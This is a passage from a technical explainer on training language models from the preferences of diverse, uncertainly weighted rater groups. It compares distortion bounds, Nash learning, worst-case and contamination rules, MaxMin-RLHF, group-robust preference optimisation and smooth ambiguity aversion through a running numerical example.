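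They tested the sign estimator by using GPT-4o-mini to simulate 200 Americans, based on their answers to a long survey, and collecting preferences on 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A standard pooled fit disagreed with the true average reward on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. When they exaggerated the differences between raters, the figures rose to 18% and 11%. The sign estimator also beat a method that sorts raters into two, three or five clusters and fits a reward to each, although that method uses information about who made which comparison. The results are encouraging because the simulated raters did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, but these raters also disagreed only mildly, with preference probabilities that differed by 10 percentage points on average.

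The sign estimator does not help in the running example. With 40% from B, a majority of choices favour X over Y, so it also picks X. Two groups of different sizes with opposed preferences are not symmetric around their average, and a pooled fit goes wrong when a minority feels strongly. If the developer knows who belongs to which group, it is safer to fit a reward to each group and then take the weighted sum, although disagreement within a group can still distort that group's reward.

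### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much such errors can reduce average reward in the worst case. It puts every person's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with each gap in reward multiplied by a number β. A larger β means that people more reliably choose the response they prefer. The distortion of a training method is the highest average reward any policy could achieve, divided by the average reward of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half of the best possible average reward.

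Some distortion is unavoidable, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. Let β be 5, and suppose about 20% of people value one response, called a, at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every comparison then comes out as a fair coin toss, as it would if all the responses were equally good. Yet a has an average reward of about 0.20 and the others about 0.08. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can find a except by luck. Gölz and colleagues show that with many responses no method can guarantee a distortion below

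D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. The proof bounds the curve σ between straight lines. For any two policies, the first one's win rate exceeds one half by at most β(L·U₁ − ℓ·U₂), where U₁ and U₂ are their average rewards, L is 1/4 and ℓ is (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. If the first is the Nash policy and the second is the best policy, the first wins at least half the time, so L·U₁ − ℓ·U₂ cannot be negative, and U₂/U₁ is at most L/ℓ, which equals D(β). The argument for ordinary RLHF requires this step twice, so its bound is squared.

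| Method | Distortion for large β, if the policy may give any response | Distortion for large β, if it must stay near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per rater | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF | between about β and β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential case arises when raters mostly compare each of two responses, a and b, with a third, c, that the reference model almost never gives. The majority likes c best and a a little, and a tiny minority loves b. Because of that minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so the fit ranks b above a. The policy must stay near the reference model, so it cannot switch to c and instead mostly gives b, which almost nobody likes. This happens only when the responses that raters see differ greatly from those that the reference model gives. Brodkey,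 Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, cite a newer result by Oko and colleagues that RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β if both responses in each comparison come independently from the reference model and the developer caps extreme rewards.

These are worst cases, and typical losses can be far smaller. On a scale of 0 to 10, the running example corresponds to β = 10, for which even the best method guarantees only a fifth of the achievable reward. But with 40% from B, choosing X instead of Y gives a ratio of only 1.07 (6.2 to 5.8). The ratio also depends on where zero lies, which comparisons cannot determine.

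All these bounds concern the average over the whole population, so a method can meet them and still serve B badly. In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues extended the guarantee to groups, for systems that can give different users different answers. The developer lists the groups, which may overlap, in advance. If the groups were disjoint, running Nash learning on each would be enough. When they overlap, someone who is both over 55 and a graduate can still receive only one policy, and training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could mean 2^K training problems. Their algorithm instead keeps one policy per group and gives each user a mixture of the policies for the groups they belong to. After each comparison, it adjusts the policies of all the rater's groups. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most D(β), measured against the best single policy for that group.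 The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the share of the smallest group. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite response and the policy is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person and six overlapping groups. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population and 1.12 for picking a coffee at random. Nash learning therefore left the worst-off group further from its best option than random choice did. In a second test, a language model simulated people with different backgrounds rating six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The method scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and random choice 1.74.

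If a system can tell which group a user belongs to, the developer may not need population weights. Giving X to members of A and Z to members of B yields an aggregate reward of 9 − 3.5w, which is higher than the reward from any single response at all three values of w. But this requires traits that reveal who belongs to B, and some choices have to be the same for both groups, such as how a system answers a question in a document that everyone will read.

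## Taking the worst case over the weights

Averaging needs at least an expected weight for each group. A developer who can't defend even that can still rank policies by their aggregate reward at the least favourable weights in the plausible set, W:

maximise, over π: min over w in W of R_w(π).

In the running example, W contains 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. No response has a higher reward for B than for A, so the least favourable value is always 0.5, where X has an aggregate reward of 5.0, Y has 6.0 and Z has 5.5. The rule therefore picks Y, while averaging picked X. Randomising doesn't help here, because no lottery over the three responses has an aggregate reward above 6.0 at 0.5.

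### The axioms behind the rule

The statistician Abraham Wald recommended a rule of this kind in 1950, for problems where no prior distribution exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. The best-known justification is a theorem that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, offered as an explanation of choices like those in Ellsberg's experiment. (A journal published the paper in 1989.)

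The theorem is about acts. An act specifies what a person gets in each possible state of the world, which may be a lottery instead of a fixed prize. With Ellsberg's urn, a bet is an act and the colour of the ball is the state. Gilboa and Schmeidler impose five conditions on a person's choices:

1. The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
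3. Preferences are continuous, so a small enough change in a mixture of acts doesn't reverse a strict preference.
4. Mixing two acts, in the same proportions, with an act that has the same result in every state doesn't change which of the two is better.
5. If the person is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Choices satisfy these conditions exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks each act f by

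J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

If the person isn't indifferent between all acts, there is only one such set C.

The fifth condition expresses aversion to ambiguity as a preference for hedging. A bet on red and a bet on yellow each win with a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so the lowest probability for each is 0. If a coin toss after the draw decides which of the two bets counts, the person wins half the time when the ball is red or yellow, so the overall probability of winning is 1/3 whatever the mixture of balls. The hedge is therefore as good as the bet on black. A person with a single probability distribution would gain nothing from hedging between two equally good bets, because the mixture would be worth the same as either.

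Expected utility requires more than the fourth condition, because the ranking must survive mixing with any act, including one whose result depends on the state. Suppose a fourth response, V, is the mirror image of X, so A rates it 1 and B rates it 9. If any weights are possible, Y's lowest aggregate reward is 5 and X's is 1, so Y is better. But a policy that gives X and V equally often has a reward of 5 for both groups, while one that gives Y and V equally often has 4 for A and 7 for B. The lowest aggregate rewards are now 5 and 4, so the ranking reverses. This happens because V's high reward from B offsets X's low one, while Y has no reward that low to offset. A developer who averages over the weights never reverses a ranking this way.

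The conditions imply that J is a minimum of expected utilities. The preference for hedging makes J a concave function of the utilities in the various states, and the value of a concave function at any point is the minimum of its tangents' values there. The fourth condition ensures that raising the utility in every state by the same amount raises J by that amount. Together with the second condition, this makes every tangent an expected utility under some probability distribution, and C is the set of those distributions.

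The theorem applies to weights if the state is the group of a person drawn at random from the target population. Then w is the probability that the person belongs to B, the group's reward is the utility, and the aggregate reward is the expected utility. But the theorem derives C from the decision maker's choices and does not require C to be the set that the evidence supports. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, stress that the size of the set reflects both how little the decision maker knows and how cautious they are, so two developers could read the same survey correctly and still use different sets.

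### How the size of the set decides the answer

Because the aggregate reward is linear in w, its minimum over the three values is the same as its minimum over the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.5. A developer who takes the worst case therefore doesn't need to decide whether a compromise such as 0.2 is plausible. In this example, the choice depends only on the largest share that B might have. The worst-case choice is X if that share is below one third, Y if it is between one third and three quarters, and Z if it is higher.

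If the developer rules out no weights, either A or B could be the whole population. The lowest aggregate reward is then the reward of the worst-off group, which is 1 for X, 5 for Y and 5.5 for Z, so the rule picks Z. In this case, caution about the weights leads to the same choices as a moral principle of putting the worst-off first, but for different reasons.

The rule is also sensitive to how the developer divides people into groups, but differently from averaging. Splitting A into three groups with identical rewards changed the result of equal weighting, but it doesn't affect the worst case, because the lowest reward stays the same. Splitting off people with unusual preferences can affect it. Suppose B makes up 10% of users, and one in ten of its members, or 1% of all users, rate Y at 6 and Z at only 2. If that 1% become a group of their own and any weights are possible, Z's lowest reward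 falls from 5.5 to 2, and the rule switches to Y.

If W is convex and the training objective includes the penalty for leaving the reference model, the worst-case policy is the same policy that ordinary training would produce using the weights in W for which the best achievable objective is lowest. In the example, the developer behaves as if it knew B's share was 0.5. An algorithm can therefore look for the worst-case policy by adjusting the weights as it trains.

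### When part of the population is unknown

Between trusting one estimate and ruling out nothing, there is a simple intermediate case. Suppose a developer has reference weights w⁰ but thinks that a fraction θ of the target population could have any make-up at all. Statisticians call this contamination. The possible weights are

w = (1 − θ) · w⁰ + θ · v, where v can be any weights.

Since the aggregate reward is linear in the weights,

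R_w(π) = (1 − θ) · R_w⁰(π) + θ · R_v(π).

Only the last term depends on v. It is a weighted average of the groups' rewards, so it is lowest when v puts all its weight on the worst-off group. The worst case is therefore

(1 − θ) · R_w⁰(π) + θ · min over g of r_g(π),

a mixture of the reference average and the lowest group reward. At θ = 0 this is the ordinary aggregate at w⁰, and at θ = 1 it is the reward of the worst-off group.

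With a reference share of 0.3 for B, the worst case is 6.6 − 5.6θ for X, 6.4 − 1.4θ for Y and 5.5 for Z. X and Y are equal when 4.2θ = 0.2, so the choice moves from X to Y at θ ≈ 0.05. Y and Z are equal when 1.4θ = 0.9, so the choice moves from Y to Z at θ ≈ 0.64. The choice of Y therefore holds over a much wider range of θ than the choice of X.

The earlier recruitment example has this form. If the people who could have become raters make up 80% of the target population, and nobody knows anything about the rest, θ is 0.2. Leaving sampling error aside, B's share could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.44. The worst case is 6.12 for Y and 5.48 for X. The developer would choose X only if the unreached part of the population were smaller than 5%.

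### Sets bounded by a divergence or a cap

Contamination allows the unknown part of the population to consist entirely of one tiny group. With θ = 0.1, a group's weight could rise from a reference value of 1% to almost 11%. A developer who finds that far-fetched can choose a different limit on how far the weights may move from w⁰. The table shows where the choice changes in the running example, again with a reference share of 0.3.

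| Set | Weights it allows | X gives way to Y | Y gives way to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, θ | Each group keeps at least 1 − θ of its reference weight | θ ≈ 0.05 | θ ≈ 0.64 |
| Total variation, ρ | At most ρ of the total weight moves between groups | ρ ≈ 0.03 | ρ = 0.45 |
| Chi-squared, ρ | Σ_g (w_g − w⁰_g)² / w⁰_g ≤ ρ | ρ ≈ 0.005 | ρ ≈ 0.96 |
| Kullback-Leibler, ρ | KL(w ‖ w⁰) ≤ ρ | ρ ≈ 0.003 | ρ ≈ 0.43 |
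| Cap, c | No group gets more than c times its reference weight | c ≈ 1.1 | c = 2.5 |

With two groups, each of these sets is an interval around 0.3, and the thresholds all correspond to a largest share of one third or three quarters. With more groups, the sets have different shapes, and the choice between them matters.

The chi-squared set is the one that the earlier recipe for sampling error produces. Its worst case has a simple formula. Write δ_g for the change in group g's weight, and r̄ for the average reward at w⁰. The changes sum to zero, so they alter the aggregate reward by Σ_g δ_g · (r_g − r̄). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this sum can't fall below −√ρ times the standard deviation of the rewards across groups. The worst case is therefore

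r̄ − √ρ · SD,

as long as no weight reaches zero. In effect, a response loses points for dividing the groups. At a share of 0.3 for B, the standard deviation is 3.67 for X, 0.92 for Y and 0 for Z. With a hundred random draws the radius is 0.0384, which gives 5.88 for X and 6.22 for Y. A developer with that survey who takes the worst case picks Y.

For a Kullback-Leibler set, the worst weights are proportional to w⁰_g · exp(−r_g/λ), where λ depends on the radius, so a group's weight grows exponentially as its reward falls. Bariletto and colleagues also describe a version that allows any weights but adds a penalty for moving away from w⁰. In this version the developer chooses λ, and a policy's score is the minimum over all w of R_w(π) + λ · KL(w ‖ w⁰). As λ increases, the score moves from near the reward of the worst-off group to near the reference average.

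A cap has the most intuitive meaning. To minimize the aggregate reward, one raises the weight of the worst-off group to its cap, then that of the next worst-off, until the weights sum to one. The result is the average reward of the worst-off 1/c of the reference population. With c = 2, the worst-off half contains all of B and two sevenths of A, so B's share is 0.6 and Y wins with 5.8. Finance researchers call this kind of average conditional value at risk (CVaR).

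Developers can also apply caps and divergences to individual raters, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) reviews earlier methods that use a chi-squared set to protect minorities without demographic labels, and others that guard against the worst loss in any subpopulation above a given size. However, the people who count as worst off under this approach may simply be those whose answers are noisiest.

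Caps, chi-squared sets and Kullback-Leibler sets all give zero weight to any group whose reference weight is zero. If the reference weights come from a pool with nobody from B, these sets exclude B however large the radius. Contamination and total variation sets can give B some weight, but the developer would still need to estimate B's rewards from another source.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained language models with the widest possible set, in which any weights are plausible. The developer doesn't need to know the groups, only to choose how many there are. The method starts with one reward model for each group and repeats two steps until the assignments settle:

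1. Assign each rater to the group whose reward model makes that rater's recorded choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the raters in its group.

This is a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for finding hidden groups in data. Next, in each round, the policy-training algorithm computes every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the group with the lowest, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The group with the lowest reward can change between rounds, and over many rounds the share of updates that a group receives acts as its population weight.

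The algorithm has to compare rewards between groups to find the lowest. Adding a constant to one group's rewards could therefore change which group gets the updates, even though no rater's choices could reveal the constant.

In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. Simulated raters who liked positive reviews supplied 80% of the comparisons, and raters who liked short reviews supplied 20%. With a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote positive but long reviews. With MaxMin-RLHF, its reviews were both positive and short. This case is easy because one review can satisfy both groups. The running example is harder because nothing that A loves is also good for B.

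The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. Each of three datasets had two groups of 30 training raters, and the two groups preferred different kinds of answers. The clustering put every rater in the right group after four iterations. The baselines were single reward models trained on mixtures of the two groups in ratios from 1:1 to 10:1. On one dataset, the single model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time with a 1:1 mixture but 42% with a 10:1 mixture, which is worse than guessing.

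GPT-4 then judged the trained models' answers to 50 prompts against those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the win rates in per cent. The second group in each pair is the minority in the 10:1 mixture.

| Training | Dataset 1, first / second group | Dataset 2, first / second group | Dataset 3, first / second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
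| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Compared with the 10:1 mixture, MaxMin-RLHF raised the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the first group's. But its reward models came from an even mixture of raters, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. Against that row, the second group gained 2 to 8 points. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so these smaller gains could be chance, although all three are positive. The experiment clearly shows that a single reward model trained on a lopsided pool serves the minority poorly, but it is much weaker evidence that the maxmin objective does better than balancing the pool.

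### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, assume that the developer knows each rater's group. (They shorten the method's name to GRPO, but that acronym usually means Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that compares several answers to one prompt and has nothing to do with groups of people.) In direct preference optimisation, on which the method builds, the loss for a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the rater's actual choice. Let L_g(π) be the average loss for group g. The objective is

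minimise, over π: max over α of Σ_g α_g · L_g(π),

where α can be any set of weights. Training alternates between adjusting α and adjusting the policy:

1. Draw a group with a probability equal to its share of the data, then draw one of its comparisons.
2. Compute the loss and divide it by the group's share of the data, so that small groups don't lose out by coming up less often.
3. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of a step size times this scaled loss, then rescale all the weights to sum to one.
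4. Update the policy to reduce the scaled loss, in proportion to the group's new weight.

With two groups of equal size and weight and a step size of 0.1, a loss of 0.7 on one group raises that group's weight from 0.5 to about 0.535. Groups whose losses stay high gain weight steadily. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex, the gap between the worst-group loss and its lowest achievable value shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. The loss is convex when training adjusts only the model's last layer.

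This is quite different from maximising the lowest aggregate reward, because the loss measures how badly the policy predicts a group's choices, not how poor the group's answers are. On comparisons of X and Y, a model that predicted every choice probability exactly would still have an average loss of 0.37 for A and 0.09 for B, because A's weaker preference makes its members' choices less predictable. The algorithm would keep shifting weight to A, even though no further training could reduce A's loss.

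Ramesh and colleagues also add the rater's group to the prompt, so the model can answer A and B differently. They prove that the worst-case and ordinary objectives then have the same ideal policy, which gives each group what is best by its own rewards. With a weak penalty, A would mostly get X and B would mostly get Z, whatever the weights. The weights matter only because a real model, with limited data and training, learns some groups' preferences better than others'. The method guards against this uneven learning, but it doesn't determine which response to give when both groups have to get the same one.

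The experiments fit this reading. In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, Ramesh and colleagues compared the robust method with ordinary training and with weighting each comparison inversely to its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, the robust method did slightly better than inverse weighting. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, inverse weighting was identical to ordinary training, while the robust method still reduced the worst group's loss.

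They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. Each comparison paired a country's most popular answer, marked as preferred, with another answer picked at random. Over five runs, the robust method gave a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-off country than its ordinary counterpart, and narrowed the gap between countries. It shifted weight towards the two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst at the start. Judging by the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Both had far more data than China, so weighting countries inversely by the amount of data would have helped less. Because the most popular answer was always the preferred one, the test couldn't measure any effect on minorities within a country.

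Ramesh and colleagues accept that the objective may be too conservative and could lower average performance. They suggest a parameter that trades the worst group's loss against the average loss. If the trade-off is a weighted sum, it is the contamination formula with losses in place of rewards, and the parameter represents the fraction of the population about which the developer knows nothing.

### Small groups and bounded weights

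Later work found that optimizing for the worst case can fail the group it is meant to protect. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with minorities of between 1% and 20% of the raters. When the minority was small, MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that scored much worse for that minority than reviews from a policy trained on the minority's true rewards. The two groups came close to parity only when the minority reached about 20%. The maxmin objective can give a small group a lot of weight, but it can't correct a badly estimated reward. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of their number.

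As a remedy, Mukherjee and colleagues use all raters' comparisons to train a shared layer of the reward model, which extracts a few common traits from each answer. Each group then has its own small set of weights on those traits. Their bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size. For a group that supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, this bound is ten times smaller than one based on the group's comparisons alone, ignoring constants. On sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue tasks, the method improved on MaxMin-RLHF's win rate by up to 20%. It relies on the groups having traits in common. If B dislikes X for a reason that affects nobody else's ratings, the other raters' comparisons do little to help the model learn it.

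Noise also affects the weights. *Group Robust Preference Optimization* raises a group's weight after a high loss, but with few comparisons a high loss may be due to chance. *STaR-DRO* (2026), a method for training models to produce structured outputs, addresses this by tracking each group's difficulty over time and limiting how much extra weight any group can get. When the weights reacted too strongly, almost all the weight went to a few groups, and when they reacted too weakly, the result was close to ordinary training. Preference datasets are especially prone to noisy weights because they often have very few observations per group.

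*TPO* (Jian and Yang, October 2026) again limits how far the weights can move. It trains a policy against the worst weights within a total-variation distance ρ of the groups' shares of the training data. If B supplied 30% of the comparisons and ρ were 0.2, B's weight could rise to at most 0.5. The guarantee still depends on the smallest group, because the bound on the error in the model's parameters is inversely proportional to the fourth root of that group's number of comparisons. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as many comparisons from that group.

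Mandal proves a related result for deciding who should get a treatment, such as a place on a welfare-to-work programme. When the proportions of k known groups can vary within a bounded set, the part of the error that comes from sampling grows with √(k log k) and falls with the square root of the sample size. For the same sample size, going from two groups to eight multiplies this part of the error by about 3.5. Using more groups describes people's preferences better but makes the worst case harder to estimate.

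### Robustness to people and robustness to prompts

Many methods use the same mathematics to guard against something other than uncertain population weights. Jian and Yang separate three kinds of change between training and use: the mix of groups, the prompts a group's members send, and the choices they make between two given answers. *TPO* sets a separate radius for each. Setting the radii for prompts and choices to zero leaves only the worst case over group weights.

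*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the worst-case approach to groups of mathematics problems instead of groups of raters. On the MATH benchmark, a model trained in the ordinary way solved 33.9% of the problems in the worst group at the first attempt, and one trained with more weight on difficult groups solved 39.6%. A simpler way of shifting the weight reached 37.7% but concentrated on about 12 groups, half as many as the better one. Training can chase noisy groups of problems, just as it can with human raters. But a better model can solve two sets of problems at once, whereas training can't remove a conflict between raters, such as B's dislike of X.

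In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) replace the average win rate in Nash learning with a measure such as CVaR that emphasises bad outcomes. Applying CVaR across raters is close to capping their weights. But they mostly apply it across rival answers, which penalises a response for losing badly to some of them, regardless of who the raters are.

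This extra caution about prompts or rival answers does not help B if nearly all raters come from A. However much the prompts vary, A's members will still prefer X on the example prompt, and a policy trained on their comparisons will still give X.

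## Smooth ambiguity aversion

The worst-case rule picks Y in the running example whether a share of 0.5 for B is quite likely or a one-in-a-thousand possibility. Averaging takes the probabilities into account, but it ignores how far apart the possible results are. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that uses both. Applied to population weights, it has three steps:

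1. Compute the policy's aggregate reward, R_w(π), at each w in the plausible set.
2. Pass each of these numbers through an increasing, concave function φ.
3. Average the results over the second-order distribution, μ.

The developer then chooses the policy with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ_w μ(w) · φ(R_w(π)).

Because φ flattens as the aggregate reward rises, the rule prefers, between two policies with the same average, the one whose aggregate reward varies less with w. The function applies after the groups' rewards have been added up, so it expresses a dislike of uncertainty about w and not of inequality between A and B. (Balter and Schweizer (2021), in *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents*, apply a concave function across people instead, which does express a dislike of inequality.)

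The rule can explain the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose someone thinks that 0, 40 or 80 of the 120 balls are red, with equal probability. A bet on red has an expected payoff of 0, 3.3 or 6.7, which averages 3.3, while a bet on black always has an expected payoff of 3.3. With any strictly concave φ, the person prefers black. For the same reason, they prefer "red or yellow", which is always worth 6.7, to "black or yellow", which is worth 10, 6.7 or 3.3. They assign a probability to every possibility, but treat uncertainty about the odds differently from the odds themselves.

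### Two kinds of bet

An earlier version of the paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), derives the formula from three conditions. The conditions concern ordinary acts, such as a bet on a colour, and "second-order acts", which are bets on which probability distribution is correct.

1. Among lotteries with known odds, the person maximises expected utility, with a utility function u.
2. Among second-order acts, the person also maximises expected utility, but possibly with a different utility function, v. These choices reveal μ.
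3. The person values an ordinary act like a particular second-order act. Under each possible distribution, this second-order act pays the sure amount that the person would find as good as the ordinary act if that distribution were right.

The function φ converts the first utility scale into the second: φ(t) = v(u⁻¹(t)). It is concave exactly when the person is more averse to uncertainty about the odds than to risk with known odds. If the person dislikes both equally, φ is a straight line and the rule reduces to averaging.

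A fourth condition keeps u and v the same when the person's information changes. This separates how much ambiguity there is, which μ describes, from how much the person minds it, which φ describes. Klibanoff and colleagues regard this separation as the model's main advantage. The set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem combines the two.

The model also takes into account expected utilities between the minimum and maximum. Klibanoff and colleagues compare two acts under four equally likely probability distributions. The first act has expected utilities of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4. The second has an expected utility of 1.6 under two of the distributions and 3.4 under the other two. Both acts have the same average, minimum and maximum, so any rule that uses only these figures ranks them equally. With a strictly concave φ, the model ranks the first act higher because its expected utilities are less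 spread out.

### The exponential case

To use the rule, a developer has to choose a particular φ. The usual measure of its curvature is −φ″/φ′, which Klibanoff and colleagues call the coefficient of ambiguity aversion. The simplest concave choice keeps this coefficient at the same value, a, everywhere:

φ(t) = −exp(−a·t), with a > 0.

Klibanoff and colleagues prove that linear and exponential φ are the only functions for which adding the same constant to every utility never changes the choice. This matters for rewards fitted to comparisons, because their zero point is arbitrary. With φ(t) = log t, the choice in the running example is X. Subtracting 4 from every reward changes it to Y, although no rater's choices would change. An exponential φ avoids this problem as long as both groups' rewards shift by the same constant. A constant added to only one group's rewards changes the aggregate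 reward by an amount that depends on w, so it can still affect the choice.

The values of V are hard to interpret, because φ has distorted the scale. The certainty equivalent converts them back into rewards. It is the aggregate reward that, if it were the same at every w, would be exactly as good as the policy:

CE(π) = −(1/a) · log Σ_w μ(w) · exp(−a · R_w(π)).

When a is small, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

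CE(π) ≈ mean − (a/2) · variance,

where the mean and variance are those of the aggregate reward under μ. If the three shares in the running example are equally likely, X has a mean of 6.6 and a variance of 1.71, while Y has a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 0.11.

| a | CE of X | CE of Y | Approximation for X | Approximation for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | 6.60 | 6.40 | 6.60 | 6.40 |
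| 0.1 | 6.51 | 6.39 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 0.25 | 6.39 | 6.39 | 6.39 | 6.39 |
| 0.5 | 6.19 | 6.37 | 6.17 | 6.37 |
| 1 | 5.88 | 6.35 | 5.75 | 6.35 |
| 5 | 5.22 | 6.19 | 2.33 | 6.13 |
| No limit (worst case) | 5.00 | 6.00 | – | – |

The choice moves from X to Y when a is about 0.25. It never moves to Z, however large a is. Y has a higher aggregate reward than Z at all three shares, so no increasing φ can rank Z above Y.

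Once a exceeds about 1.9, the approximation rates X below 5.0, the lowest reward that X has at any of the three shares. Once a exceeds about 17, it rates Y below Z. A developer who subtracts a large multiple of the variance can therefore choose a response that is worse than another whatever w turns out to be.

If the policy can randomize between responses, the best policy shifts gradually from X to Y as a increases. It always gives X below a ≈ 0.16 and always gives Y above a ≈ 0.63. In between, it mixes them, much as an investor divides money between a risky asset and a safe one. At a = 0.25, the best policy gives each response about half the time and has a certainty equivalent of 6.42, slightly higher than that of either response alone.

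With a = 1, the developer gives Y. If a better survey narrowed the three possible shares to 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, still equally likely, the developer would switch to X with the same a, and would prefer Y only if a were above about 5.3. The developer would also give X if the three original shares were still possible but 0.5 had a probability of only 1%, with the rest split equally between 0.1 and 0.3. The certainty equivalents would then be 7.04 for X and 6.57 for Y. Under the worst-case rule, the developer would give Y in all three cases.

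### An adversary who pays to change the probabilities

The exponential rule has a second reading that brings it close to the worst case. Imagine an adversary who, after seeing the policy, can replace the second-order distribution μ with another one, ν, to make the expected aggregate reward as low as possible. The change has a cost, proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence of ν from μ, which counts in the policy's favour. The policy's score is

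min over ν of Σ_w ν(w) · R_w(π) + (1/a) · KL(ν ‖ μ).

This score equals the certainty equivalent. To see why, write N for the sum Σ_w μ(w) · exp(−a · R_w(π)) and define a tilted distribution

ν\*(w) = μ(w) · exp(−a · R_w(π)) / N.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R_w(π) = −(1/a) · [log(ν\*(w)/μ(w)) + log N]. Substituting this for R_w(π) in the score turns the expression to be minimised into

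(1/a) · KL(ν ‖ ν\*) − (1/a) · log N.

Only the first term depends on ν. It is never negative and is zero only when ν = ν\*, so the adversary chooses ν\*. This leaves −(1/a) · log N, which is the certainty equivalent.

For X with a = 1, the adversary raises the probability that B's share is 0.5 from 33% to 80%. This lowers the expected reward from 6.60 to 5.36, and the penalty for changing the probabilities adds back 0.52, which gives the 5.88 in the table. For Y, the adversary raises the same probability only to 47%, because a high share for B lowers Y's reward less.

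As Bariletto and colleagues point out, both of the earlier rules are limits of this one. As a approaches zero, the penalty for changing μ grows without bound, and the rule becomes averaging. As a grows without bound, the penalty disappears, and the rule becomes the worst case over every w that has a positive probability under μ. How quickly it approaches the worst case depends on p, the probability of the least favourable share under μ. The certainty equivalent exceeds the lowest aggregate reward by at most log(1/p)/a. With a = 5, this bound is 0.22 if p is one third and 1.38 if p is one in a thousand.

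A small change to the policy changes the certainty equivalent by the average change in the aggregate reward under the tilted distribution ν\*. The developer can therefore train a model with this rule by running ordinary training with the mean weights under ν\* and updating them as the policy changes. These weights move smoothly, whereas in worst-case training they can jump from one extreme to another. In the running example with a = 0.25, B's mean share under ν\* is exactly one third at the best policy. The best policy can mix X and Y because they tie at that share.

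Two related families of rules don't need a second-order distribution. In *Decision theory under uncertainty*, Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009) describe variational preferences, which score an act by the minimum, over possible probabilities, of its expected utility plus a penalty c that depends on those probabilities. If c is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the score is the worst case over the set. If c is proportional to a Kullback-Leibler divergence, this is the penalised rule from the previous section. Exponential smooth preferences also belong to this family, with c(w) equal to the smallest penalty at which the adversary can make w the mean share. The α-maxmin rule scores an act by α times its lowest expected utility plus 1 − α times its highest. In the running example, its choice changes from X to Y at α ≈ 0.58. It can be less cautious than the worst-case rule, but still ignores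 all expected utilities between the lowest and highest. Etner and colleagues add that α is hard to interpret, because the set of probabilities also reflects some aversion to uncertainty, and α = 1/2 doesn't generally correspond to averaging.

### The same formula for uncertain reward models

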